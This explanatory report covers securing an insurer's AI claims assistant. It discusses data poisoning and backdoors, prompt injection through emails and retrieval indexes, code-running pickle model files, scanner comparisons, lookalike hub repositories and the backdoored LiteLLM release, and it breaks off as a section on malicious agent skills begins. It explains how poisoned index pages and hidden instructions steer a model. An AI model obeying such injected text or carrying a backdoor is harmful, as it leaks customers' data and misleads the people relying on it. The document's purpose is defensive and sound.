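# Securing AI systems inside organisations: model supply chains, training-data provenance and access control

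## What an organisation's AI system is made of and where it can be attacked

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Organisations connect these models to their own documents, databases and email so that they can use them to draft letters, search records and answer requests. Securing such a system means preventing unauthorised people from changing how it behaves, reading the data that passes through it, or copying it.

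Much of the work of securing an AI system is ordinary computer security, but AI adds two difficulties. First, a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in other software, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the behaviour. Second, a running model receives its instructions and the material it processes as a single stream of text, so an outsider who can add text to that stream may be able to give the model instructions.

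Few organisations build every part of their AI system themselves. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An organisation's exposure to attack depends on which of these jobs it does itself. *AI Supply Chain*, a research page from GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford, contrasts firms that train models on their own premises with firms that host a model somebody else trained.

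### The parts of a claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer runs an assistant for its claims handlers. When a customer emails about a burst pipe, the assistant reads the message, finds the relevant pages of the claims manual, looks up the customer's claim and drafts a reply, which it can also send.

The core of the system is the base weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The insurer downloaded them as an open-weight model, one that anybody may download, run and change, from a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The download also contains a tokeniser, which cuts text into the units the model processes, as well as configuration files and sometimes program code. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, warns that a change to any file the model needs to run can introduce a malicious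 action or make the model worse.

The model's publisher trained it on a very large body of text, usually mostly from the internet. The insurer then fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of data, here 40,000 past claims letters. Its engineers left the base weights unchanged and stored the result as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software applies on top of the base. With the adapter loaded, the model writes drafts in the insurer's style. The assistant can run without either set of training data, but traces of the data may remain in the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe how models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. An adapter made from customers' letters therefore deserves the same protection as the letters.

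Fine-tuning is a poor way to keep a model up to date with this month's payout limits. For those the insurer keeps a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which software adds passages to the model's input. It holds policy wordings, the claims manual and incoming email. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out how this arrangement, known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, works. A program called an encoder turns each text in the store into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, an encoder does the same to the question. The software then scores every text T against the question Q:

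score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for texts, and Sim measures how similar two lists are. The software pastes the k best-scoring texts into the model's input before the model answers. This does not change the model's weights. The embeddings need protection because an attacker who copies them can reconstruct much of the original wording, according to OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*.

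The insurer's developers also wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software puts before every request. These might include writing plainly and never promising payment before a handler has approved the claim. The model receives the instructions as text, in the same input as the customer's email.

The assistant is an agent because it has two tools, one that queries the claims database and one that sends mail. To query the database, the model produces a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the query and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. This software sits between the model and the database, and it matters a good deal for security because it can reject requests.

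The last components are the software libraries that load the weights and run the index, and the accounts the programs use to log on. The assistant reaches the claims database through its own account. If that account can read every customer's file, anyone who manages to direct the assistant can make it read any of them.

### Four classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by whether the attacker controls the training data, the model's parameters or the documents the model will read, or can only send it queries. An organisation can sort attacks in a similar way, by what the attacker touches and when.

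An attacker can deliver malicious files or software by tampering with something the insurer will download. The harm begins when a computer opens or installs it. Some model files, including those in the pickle format, can run code as they load. The model may then still draft good letters while the attacker's program runs on the same server.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants or alters training data to change the weights the model learns. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, covers changes to both the data and its labels, and notes that the resulting weakness may be hard to detect. The weakness can be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A malware scanner is of little use against a backdoor because the model file contains no malicious code, only weights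 that produce the wrong output when the trigger appears.

One variant has features of both classes. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes poisoning of the data itself from an attacker taking an existing model, fine-tuning it on poisoned data and passing it on. The altered model reaches the insurer as a file, as malware does, but it belongs with poisoning because the harm comes from what the model has learned. The insurer is at a further disadvantage because the training took place somewhere it cannot inspect.

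Prompt injection needs no access to training. The attacker supplies text that the running model reads, and the model follows instructions in it that the insurer never gave. A user can type such text directly. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email from a claimant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that this is hard to fix because defences that mark some text as data try to impose a distinction between data and instructions that the technology does not inherently make. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with real powers that an outsider can trick it into using.

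Model theft copies a model without changing the system's behaviour. A thief can copy the weight files, or can send the model many queries and train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OWASP's *2. Input threats* groups distillation with prompt injection because both work through inputs to a running system. The two are better kept separate when choosing controls, because a limit on the number of queries slows distillation but does almost nothing against a prompt injection in a single email.

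A thief might want the claims assistant's adapter. The base weights are public, so, as OWASP points out, nobody needs to steal them. The adapter reflects the insurer's own work and may contain fragments of its customers' letters. An attacker who had it could also test hostile emails on a private copy of the assistant until one worked, and the insurer would see none of the failed attempts.

| Attacker's position | Entry point | Possible result | Class |
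|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with an account on the model hub | Model file that contains code | The attacker's program runs on the insurer's server | Malicious file |
| Contractor who prepares the 40,000 letters | Altered letters in the training set | Drafts favour payment whenever a claim names a certain repair firm | Data poisoning |
| Anyone who can send the insurer an email | Instructions hidden in an attachment | The assistant looks up another customer's claim and mails out the details | Prompt injection |
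| Intruder on the file server | The adapter file | A competitor or criminal holds a working copy | Model theft |
| User with a valid login | A long series of queries | An imitation trained on the assistant's answers | Model theft |

A single intrusion can involve several rows of the table. OWASP notes that outside software often runs in the environment that holds the training data, so a malicious package could rewrite the insurer's claims letters before fine-tuning starts. The adapter trained on those letters would then be poisoned, and removing the package would not repair it.

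### A hostile document in the retrieval index

An attacker who adds a page to the shared folder that feeds the index can change the assistant's answers without touching the weights. This could be classed as either poisoning or injection.

Published schemes differ on how to classify the poisoning of a retrieval index. Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both false information and planted instructions. OWASP calls the manipulation of retrieved data "very similar to data poisoning" and argues that the controls on training data should also apply to an index, because an index steers the model's behaviour much as training data does. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which presents an index-poisoning attack, distinguishes such attacks from ordinary data poisoning because the latter affects the learned parameters, while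 poisoning an index can affect answers without retraining.

The hostile page is not data poisoning in the strict sense, although the symptoms are similar, because the repair is different. The insurer can restore the original answers by deleting the page and rebuilding the index, but deleting a poisoned letter after fine-tuning leaves the adapter unchanged, so somebody has to retrain it or throw it away.

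Whether a page planted in the index counts as prompt injection depends on what the page contains. If it tells the model to send the claim file to a certain address whenever someone asks about water damage, that is indirect prompt injection, delivered through the index. A planted page might instead state, in the style of the claims manual, that the payout limit for water damage has doubled. This page contains no instruction, and the model is working as intended when it repeats the false figure. "Index poisoning" is a fair name for this second case.

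Zou and colleagues identified two conditions that such a false page must meet to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the page scores highly enough against the target question to be among the k retrieved texts. The generation condition is that it leads the model to the attacker's answer when the model reads it as context. These conditions can conflict, since a page that simply repeated the question would score very well but answer nothing. The researchers meet both by joining two pieces of text, one written to resemble the question and one written to support the false answer. Neither piece has to contain a command, so a filter that looks for commands can miss the page.

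An insurer that mislabels an attack may pay for the wrong defence. The best protection against the page with the order is to restrict the tools, so that the software blocks any attempt to mail a claim file to an address outside the claim, whatever the model has read. This restriction does not help against the false limit, which does its damage once a handler believes the draft. To prevent that, the insurer needs to control who may write to the claims manual and check each page before it enters the index. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent the poisoning of a document store. The survey also found far more published attacks that plant material before retrieval than defences that act at that stage.

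Conversely, a defence against false facts may not stop planted instructions. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence built for false facts in an index, which combines a specially trained retriever with a further safeguard while the model generates its answer. The paper suggests that this might catch some planted instructions, but does not test or claim it. An organisation that bought such a product to stop "RAG poisoning", in MITRE's broad sense of the term, could be protected against only one of the two attacks.

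Controls on writing to the index help against both kinds of page, and OWASP recommends recording the source, writer and time of each entry so that staff can trace and remove a bad one. Email undermines these controls because anyone can write to the insurer's inbox and the insurer indexes what arrives. In a similar example from OWASP, a customer sends a support request containing an invented returns policy, an agent saves a summary to a shared store, and other agents then repeat the policy to other customers. It would be sensible to keep email in a separate part of the claims assistant's index and never draw payout rules from it. OWASP concedes that telling honest updates from hostile ones remains difficult at scale, which is a reason to rely more on restricting who can write than on judging what they wrote.

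The false limit can become data poisoning in the strict sense if handlers repeat it in letters and the insurer later trains a new adapter on those letters. The error is then in the adapter's weights, and deleting the page will no longer remove it.

### Three questions to ask of any model

An organisation should be able to find out who trained a model it runs, on what data, and under what rules on what the model may do, but many cannot. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the London defence institute RUSI, says that buyers of AI products often have little or no insight into the underlying training, datasets or weights, and that trust is "frequently assumed rather than verified".

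The publisher trained the claims assistant's base model, and the insurer's own engineers trained the adapter. The evidence of where each part came from is mostly cryptographic. A signature ties a file to the holder of a particular key, and a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, lets the insurer confirm that the file running on its server is the one it approved. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the models, datasets and software in the system so that staff know which files to check. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well, because a careless or dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned model.

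Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, an opinion article, recommends keeping tamper-evident logs of where training data came from, who approved it and how it was transformed. The insurer can keep such logs for its 40,000 letters, including a hash of each one. For the base model, the insurer depends on what the publisher discloses, because nobody can recover a full list of training documents from the weights.

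The evidence an insurer needs for a policy limit depends on where the limit is set. If it is in a contract or licence, the insurer can read the document. If the publisher trained it into the model, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, the insurer has to rely on tests, which cover only the inputs that the testers thought to try. If software around the model enforces it, the insurer can check the permission settings and the log of refused requests. Software enforcement is the strongest of the three against prompt injection because, as OWASP argues, an agent cannot use a tool if the infrastructure denies it access, regardless of the instructions the model receives.

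All three questions concern the model, so even good answers to them don't cover the index. The insurer could have a signed base model, complete records for its adapter and tight permissions on both tools, and still pay twice what it owes on a burst-pipe claim because someone edited a page of the indexed manual. Its inventory therefore has to list the index, the system prompt and the weights, with a named owner for each.

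## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Some model file formats store instructions alongside the weights, and a program that opens such a file carries them out. Whoever made the file chose those instructions, so a malicious file can run code on the insurer's server as it loads.

### How a pickle file runs a program

The best known of these formats is pickle, the Python programming language's built-in tool for saving objects to disk. Most AI developers work in Python, so pickle was convenient, and PyTorch, the main software library for building models, adopted it.

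Inside a running program, a model is an object made of smaller objects: layers, settings, and the large grids of numbers, called tensors, that hold the weights. When a developer saves the model, pickle writes out a list of instructions for rebuilding all of these. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the small interpreter inside Python that later follows the list. It keeps its working material on a stack, a pile from which it takes the top item first, and it goes roughly like this:

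1. An import instruction gives the name of a function. The interpreter finds that function on the computer and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions add the function's inputs, such as the shape of a tensor.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its inputs off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
4. A build instruction fills in an object's remaining details.
5. At the stop instruction, whatever lies on top of the stack is the finished model.

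A legitimate file has to import and call ordinary library functions to rebuild tensors and layers, but pickle does not limit which functions a file may name. Python comes with functions that delete files, open network connections and start other programs, and an attacker can write a model file that calls one of them. The function runs with the same rights as the person or service account that loaded the file. The file's remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model afterwards.

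Pickle was designed to let files run code when they are loaded, and its dangers have been publicly known since at least 2011. The Linux news site LWN quotes the warning in Python's documentation, "Only unpickle data you trust."

A file's name doesn't reliably show whether it contains pickle, because pickle instructions are often inside another kind of file, such as an archive ending in .pt or .bin. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) had to check files with 13 different endings when they searched the model hub Hugging Face for pickle.

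### What safetensors leaves out, and the risks that remain

Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file holds a short text header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the tensors' numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so the loading program has nothing to run. Independent auditors have examined it, and Kellas and colleagues treat it as secure. It moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

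Using a model's weights requires a program that does the arithmetic with them. For common model designs, that program is part of a library the insurer has already installed. For newer designs, the publisher often ships Python files with the weights, and the library downloads and runs them if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. A downloaded model can therefore run code from an unknown publisher even if its weights are in the safetensors format.

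Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code of this kind in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. A repository is the folder in which a publisher keeps a model's files. Nearly two thirds of the repositories with such code were for generating text, which is what the claims assistant does. The code runs with the user's full privileges, and none of the five hubs in the study fully isolates it. The researchers also read about 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata.

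A search of the code for known signs of malware found no clear evidence of any. This is mildly reassuring, but a signature search finds only patterns that have already been catalogued. The scanners Hugging Face uses focus on model files and check the accompanying code much less.

A format that stores models as plain text or data can also be unsafe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two formats, from the libraries Keras and Skops, that describe a whole model in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Both had security features, but the researchers found six ways to bypass them and run code of their choice. The maintainers have since fixed all six. The weakness was in the loading software, which looked up and used whatever functions the file described, much as pickle does. Safetensors avoids this because its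 header can describe only tensors.

Labels also influence people. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models and showed them two versions of a Keras script. When the option named "safe_mode" was off, 83% worried about the file running code, compared with 15% when it was on. The survey was small, but it suggests that the name alone accounted for much of the difference.

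Converting a pickle file to safetensors usually requires loading it first, which runs any malicious code it contains. An online service that converts files for many customers is therefore an attractive target, since an attacker who took it over could alter the weights in every customer's output, and the altered files would still be valid safetensors. Kellas and colleagues also found that publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file in the repository, so a careless download may still fetch it.

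### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025 there were 16,661 of these, and 44.9% contained a pickle file. Repositories with a pickle file but no safetensors copy accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

More recently, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), an average of about ten per repository among those 929.

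The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% exaggerates the change, because the earlier survey included popular repositories of any age and the later one only those from the previous year. The methods of identifying pickle files also differed. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues tested 1,266 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and ruled out 580. It seems that publishers of new models use pickle much less than they used to, while older pickle files remain in heavy use.

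Qin and colleagues write that 9.3% of repositories "rely on" pickle, but "rely on" is probably too strong, because a repository can hold both a pickle file and a safetensors copy of the same weights. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of well-known language models that included an extra pickle file just to record the training settings. Such a file is still dangerous if someone loads it.

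### Scanners, fixed lists and derived policies

A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it and reports operations that look dangerous. Most scanners check function names against a list of known bad or known good ones, and attackers and researchers have repeatedly found ways to evade them. Files in formats that the scanners don't support can also be labelled safe. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two working attacks in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported, and the site labelled both files "Safe".

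A restricted loader refuses to import any function outside a short fixed list. PyTorch has used one, the weights-only unpickler, by default since version 2.6. The loader can block an attack without recognising it, but it also rejects harmless models that use functions outside the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would reject. The maintainers of flair, a language library, responded to this problem by switching off the restriction in their own code, which left their users without the protection.

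PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, derives two lists for each library from the library's source code. It starts from the definition of the model's class, the template from which the library makes such models. It then works out what types of object the model can contain, what those objects can contain in turn, and which functions are needed to restore them. One list contains the functions and classes that a file may import, and a much shorter one contains those it may call. For sentence-transformers, a popular library for turning text into embeddings, the lists have 1,087 and 61 entries.

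PickleBall then enforces the lists while the model loads. If a file imports anything not on them, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object, which raises an error only if the model uses it. This lets some harmless models load even though their files import things they never use. Generating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them slowed loading by about 2%.

The team tested PickleBall on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. It blocked all the malicious models but also 51 of the harmless ones (20.2%). PyTorch's fixed list also blocked every malicious model, but it rejected 95 harmless ones (37.7%).

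DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, is a scanner that checks how a file uses a function as well as the function's name. It uses the normal library to find the pickle instructions, then works through them without running the risky ones and records what each would have done. It discards the routine steps, which cuts the record by almost 90%, and passes the rest to a large language model, which classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else.

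Tested on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the older scanners.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files wrongly blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Test by Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 harmless* | | | |
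| ModelScan | Scanner with a list of bad functions | 9 | 16 (6.3%) |
| PyTorch weights-only | Loader with a fixed list | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Loader with a list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |
| *Test by Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 harmless* | | | |
| ModelScan | Scanner with a list of bad functions | 8.4% of those it could read | 4.9% of those it could read |
| PickleScan | Scanner with lists of good and bad functions | None of those it could read | 28.7% of those it could read |
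| DITTO | Scanner with a language model | 0 | 7 on average (0.7%) |

ModelScan could not read about a fifth of the files in the second test, so its error rates there look better than they should.

Harmless models and attacks can use the same functions, which makes it harder to catch attacks without blocking harmless models. For example, attackers can use getattr, a standard Python function that fetches a named part of an object, but many image-recognition models from the YOLO family also use it when they load. A tool that checks only function names must either allow getattr everywhere and risk letting an attack through, or block it and break those models.

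Because malicious files are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, then at the rates above PickleScan would flag about 2,900 harmless files for each malicious one, and DITTO about 70. Most people would start clicking past the warnings after a few dozen false ones.

DITTO is much better than PickleBall on this measure, but the two fail in different ways. If PickleBall's list leaves out something a harmless model needs, the model breaks and an engineer has to fix it, whereas if DITTO's language model approves a malicious file, the user loads it and the attack runs. DITTO's results also depend heavily on which language model it uses. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, false alarms fell to three but DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations of an attack. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite,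 it made no mistakes.

An attacker could also put text in the file designed to make the language model approve it. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, though its developers accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. PickleBall avoids this risk because it does not use a language model, but it cannot rule out an attack built entirely from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack against PickleBall but left open whether one is possible.

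The perfect detection scores deserve some caution. Of DITTO's 92 malicious files, 83 came from the PickleBall collection, so the two results are far from independent. Nearly all of that collection consists of files that earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face, so attacks that evade those scanners would mostly be missing from both tests.

The false-alarm figures depend heavily on which libraries the researchers included. YOLO models made up 63 of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall test and 44 of the 51 that PickleBall wrongly blocked. Without them, it would have wrongly blocked 7 of 189, or just under 4%. Kellas and colleagues attribute most of the YOLO failures to inconsistent naming inside the files, while Qin and colleagues attribute them to the models' use of functions such as getattr. If naming is the main cause, the problem should be fixable.

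For an organisation choosing now, the restricted loader is the better main defence because it can stop an attack that nobody has seen before. A scanner is a useful extra. DITTO is most useful when the loader has refused a file and an engineer needs to know why, since it reports which functions the file calls and with what inputs.

### Malicious files found on Hugging Face

Researchers have found real attacks on the hub. Digregorio and colleagues cite work published in 2024 that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring. Some of the malicious pickle files found in this period collected details of the victim's computer, some stole passwords or access keys, and some opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. Kellas and colleagues cite a fivefold rise in one year in the rate of malicious model uploads.

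In April 2025, the security company Protect AI reported a much larger number, 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. These are scanner warnings, and one model can trigger many of them. Scanners often flag harmless files, so the total is weak evidence of how many of those models were malicious.

There is less evidence for 2026, and it consists mostly of false alarms. Qin and colleagues collected pickle files, 21 of which Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used getattr in the normal way. They also inspected 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result from the hub and found nothing malicious.

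The 2026 evidence suggests that an "unsafe" label on a popular model is more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of an attack, but a user who assumes this may open a file that really is malicious. The study covered only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so it doesn't show that the attacks have stopped. A malicious upload may never become that popular, or may disappear when somebody reports it. An attacker who wants a particular victim can also skip the hub and send the file by email.

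### Loading the claims assistant's models

The insurer can avoid most of this by choosing its files carefully. It should download the base weights as safetensors, not pickle, and keep trust_remote_code switched off. If the model won't load that way, the simplest option is another model whose design the standard library supports. Failing that, an engineer has to read the publisher's code and pin the download to the exact version they read, as Siddiq and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, someone who hijacked the publisher's account could change the code after the review.

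The adapter should be in safetensors too, even though the insurer's own engineers made it. *CWE-502*, a programming guide from the open-source security group OpenSSF, advises checking even trusted data for tampering. An intruder who replaced a pickle adapter on the file server could run a program on every machine that loaded it. With a safetensors adapter, the intruder could still change how the assistant writes its letters, but could not run a program that way.

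The retrieval index's encoder is also a downloaded model and needs the same checks. If it is only available as a pickle file, PyTorch's restricted loader will probably accept it, since all 76 sentence-transformers models in the PickleBall test loaded under the loader's fixed allowlist.

All of the loader's failures in that test came from four of the 16 libraries, including the two for YOLO models. None of the 63 YOLO models loaded under the fixed list. If the insurer decided to add a YOLO model that looks for water damage in customers' photographs, an engineer with a deadline would be tempted to turn the restriction off, which would be a serious mistake on the production server.

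A safer way is to open the file on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or access keys. If the pickle file is hostile, its program will have no credentials to steal and no way to reach the claims database or the mail tool. The engineer loads the model on this machine, saves its weights as safetensors, copies out only that file and wipes the machine. The production server then combines those weights with code from the library, which the insurer has obtained separately.

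Even if nothing seemed to happen during the conversion, nobody should load the original file on the production server, since a hostile program can delay its actions or do nothing when it detects no network. The insurer should also test the converted model before using it, because a hostile program could have altered the weights during the conversion, and changing the format does not remove a backdoor that was already in them.

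## Model hubs, lookalike names and software dependencies

An organisation that avoids every unsafe file format can still install malware by downloading the wrong file. An attacker may imitate a well-known model's name, register a name its owner has abandoned, or add malicious code to a software library that the model needs. The download then arrives through the usual channel.

### From a name in a script to a file on disk

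The insurer's engineers fetch their base model with a short script. Suppose the script asks for example-lab/letters-8b, where example-lab is the publisher's account on Hugging Face and letters-8b is the repository. When the script runs on a new server, this happens:

1. The loading library sends the name to the hub.
2. The hub finds whichever repository has that name today.
3. The script gives no version, so the hub selects the latest one. Hugging Face stores repositories in Git, a system that keeps a history of changes, and each saved state of a repository, called a commit, has its own hash.
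4. The library downloads the files in that commit and stores them on the server.
5. The script loads the model from the stored files.

The engineers specified only the model's name, so the hub selects the repository and version each time a new server is set up. A server set up in June may therefore run a different model from the one the insurer tested in March. Usually the model has changed because the publisher released an update, but someone who stole the publisher's password could also have released one.

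Looking up a model by name is also risky when a publisher closes or renames its account. If the hub later lets a stranger register the old account name, the stranger can create a new repository called letters-8b, and the insurer's script will download it without an error. This can happen even if nobody at the insurer mistyped anything and the script has worked for years.

Pinning a download means writing the exact version into the script. If the engineers pin the commit's hash, later releases do not change what the script downloads. The stranger's repository does not contain that commit, so the download fails, which is the right outcome for the insurer.

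A version number is a weaker pin than a hash because somebody can often change what the number refers to. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a security scanner that many developers run automatically when they build software. According to Akamai, an internet security company, the group pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub to malicious code. Developers who had pinned one of those tags ran the malicious code. Pinning the original commit's hash would have kept them on the original code.

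Ordinary software packages had a similar gap. PyPI, the public index from which most Python programs get their libraries, used to let projects add files to old releases. An attacker who stole a project's upload credentials could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a July notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). PyPI's staff knew of no attack that had used the gap.

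| Event | Script gives only a name | Script gives a version number or tag | Script gives a hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief releases a malicious new version | Fetches it | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version |
| A thief moves an existing tag to malicious code | May fetch it | Fetches it | Keeps the original |
| A stranger re-registers the publisher's name | Fetches the stranger's model | Fetches it if the stranger reuses the tag | Download fails |
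| An engineer copies a lookalike name from the start | Fetches the fake | Fetches the fake | Fetches the fake, and the hash matches |

The last row shows the main limit of pinning, which is that a matching hash confirms that a file has not changed, but not that the first copy was genuine. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody at the insurer has to review new versions and update the pins.

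### When the hub itself is broken into

Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026. After any such break-in, users urgently need to know whether the intruders changed any public models or datasets. The name, version history, scan results and hashes that a user sees on a hub all come from the same site, so an intruder with enough access could in principle replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it.

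An insurer that recorded its own hashes before July can check its models without relying on the hub's account of what happened. It can download them again, compute the hashes and compare them with its records. Any mismatch in a pinned version needs an explanation. If the insurer also keeps its own copies of the approved files, the claims assistant can keep running while engineers investigate or while the hub is offline.

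This check doesn't work for a model that the insurer first downloaded after the break-in, because the insurer has no earlier hash to compare. The engineers would need a hash from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website or another firm that downloaded the model before the break-in.

### The fake OpenAI model

In May 2026 a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. Someone had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word into a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer, the AI security company that found the fake, described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

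The copied description differed from the original only in telling users to run a program that came with the model. The program printed fake training output, then quietly fetched a command from a public website and ran it. On Windows, this led to malware that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a visible error.

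A safe file format such as safetensors would not have protected anyone who followed the instructions, and neither would turning off trust_remote_code, because users ran the program by hand. Pinning would not have helped much either, because the command was on a different website and the attacker could change it without changing the repository's hash.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore a very poor guide to how many people ran the malware, and a high count is poor evidence that a model is genuine.

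Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained nearly the same program. Their names borrowed from well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Their owner had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier.

Attackers can also register names that no real publisher has used. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. In the Help Net Security interview *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security firm Zentera Systems, describes a campaign called Phantom Raven, in which attackers look for these invented names and publish malware under them. A developer who follows the assistant's advice gets a package that installs normally and matches the recommended name exactly.

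The best protection against both tricks is to get the name from the real publisher's website. At the insurer, one person could check each new name this way, record the hash and put the files on an internal server for everyone else to download.

### The backdoored LiteLLM release

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to models from many companies through one interface. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both searched the computer they were installed on for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to the attacker.

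LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack's probable origin to Trivy, a scanner the project ran in its build process. The compromised scanner appears to have exposed credentials that let the attacker upload directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The public source code contained no malicious changes, so nobody could have found the attack by reading it.

According to *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by the research company FutureSearch, the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, while in 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started. Installing a package starts Python, so installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. A bug made the malware in this version launch copies of itself endlessly, which drew attention to the attack. Without the bug, people might have taken much longer to notice.

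Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours 32 minutes. The two download counts work out to roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so they differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the site and carried out the quarantine. Neither download count is a count of victims, because one automated build system can download the same package many times a day.

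The incident is good evidence for pinning. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time were unpinned and took the latest version. People who used the project's official container image, which bundles LiteLLM with everything it needs, were unaffected because its builders had pinned their dependencies.

Many people would have received LiteLLM without asking for it, because other packages install it automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Some set only a minimum version, while others set a maximum too high to exclude them, such as anything below 2.0, which includes the malicious 1.82.8. Only 209 had pinned an exact safe version.

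An agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, may well have installed LiteLLM on the insurer's server. To control such indirect installs, a lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package in an application, including those that other packages bring in, and the installer refuses anything that doesn't match. According to PyPI, pip freeze, a command for listing installed packages, does not produce a real lock file because it records versions without hashes.

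PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in the last few days. Someone reported the malicious LiteLLM release 1 hour 19 minutes after it appeared, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided it. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the organisation makes an exception for them.

If the insurer had installed 1.82.8, deleting it would not have been enough, because the attacker might already have had the password to the claims database and the key to the mail account. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

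### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is an add-on for an agent, consisting mainly of written instructions that the agent follows, sometimes with code. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. An agent that installs a malicious skill may follow its instructions with all the access its user has given it.

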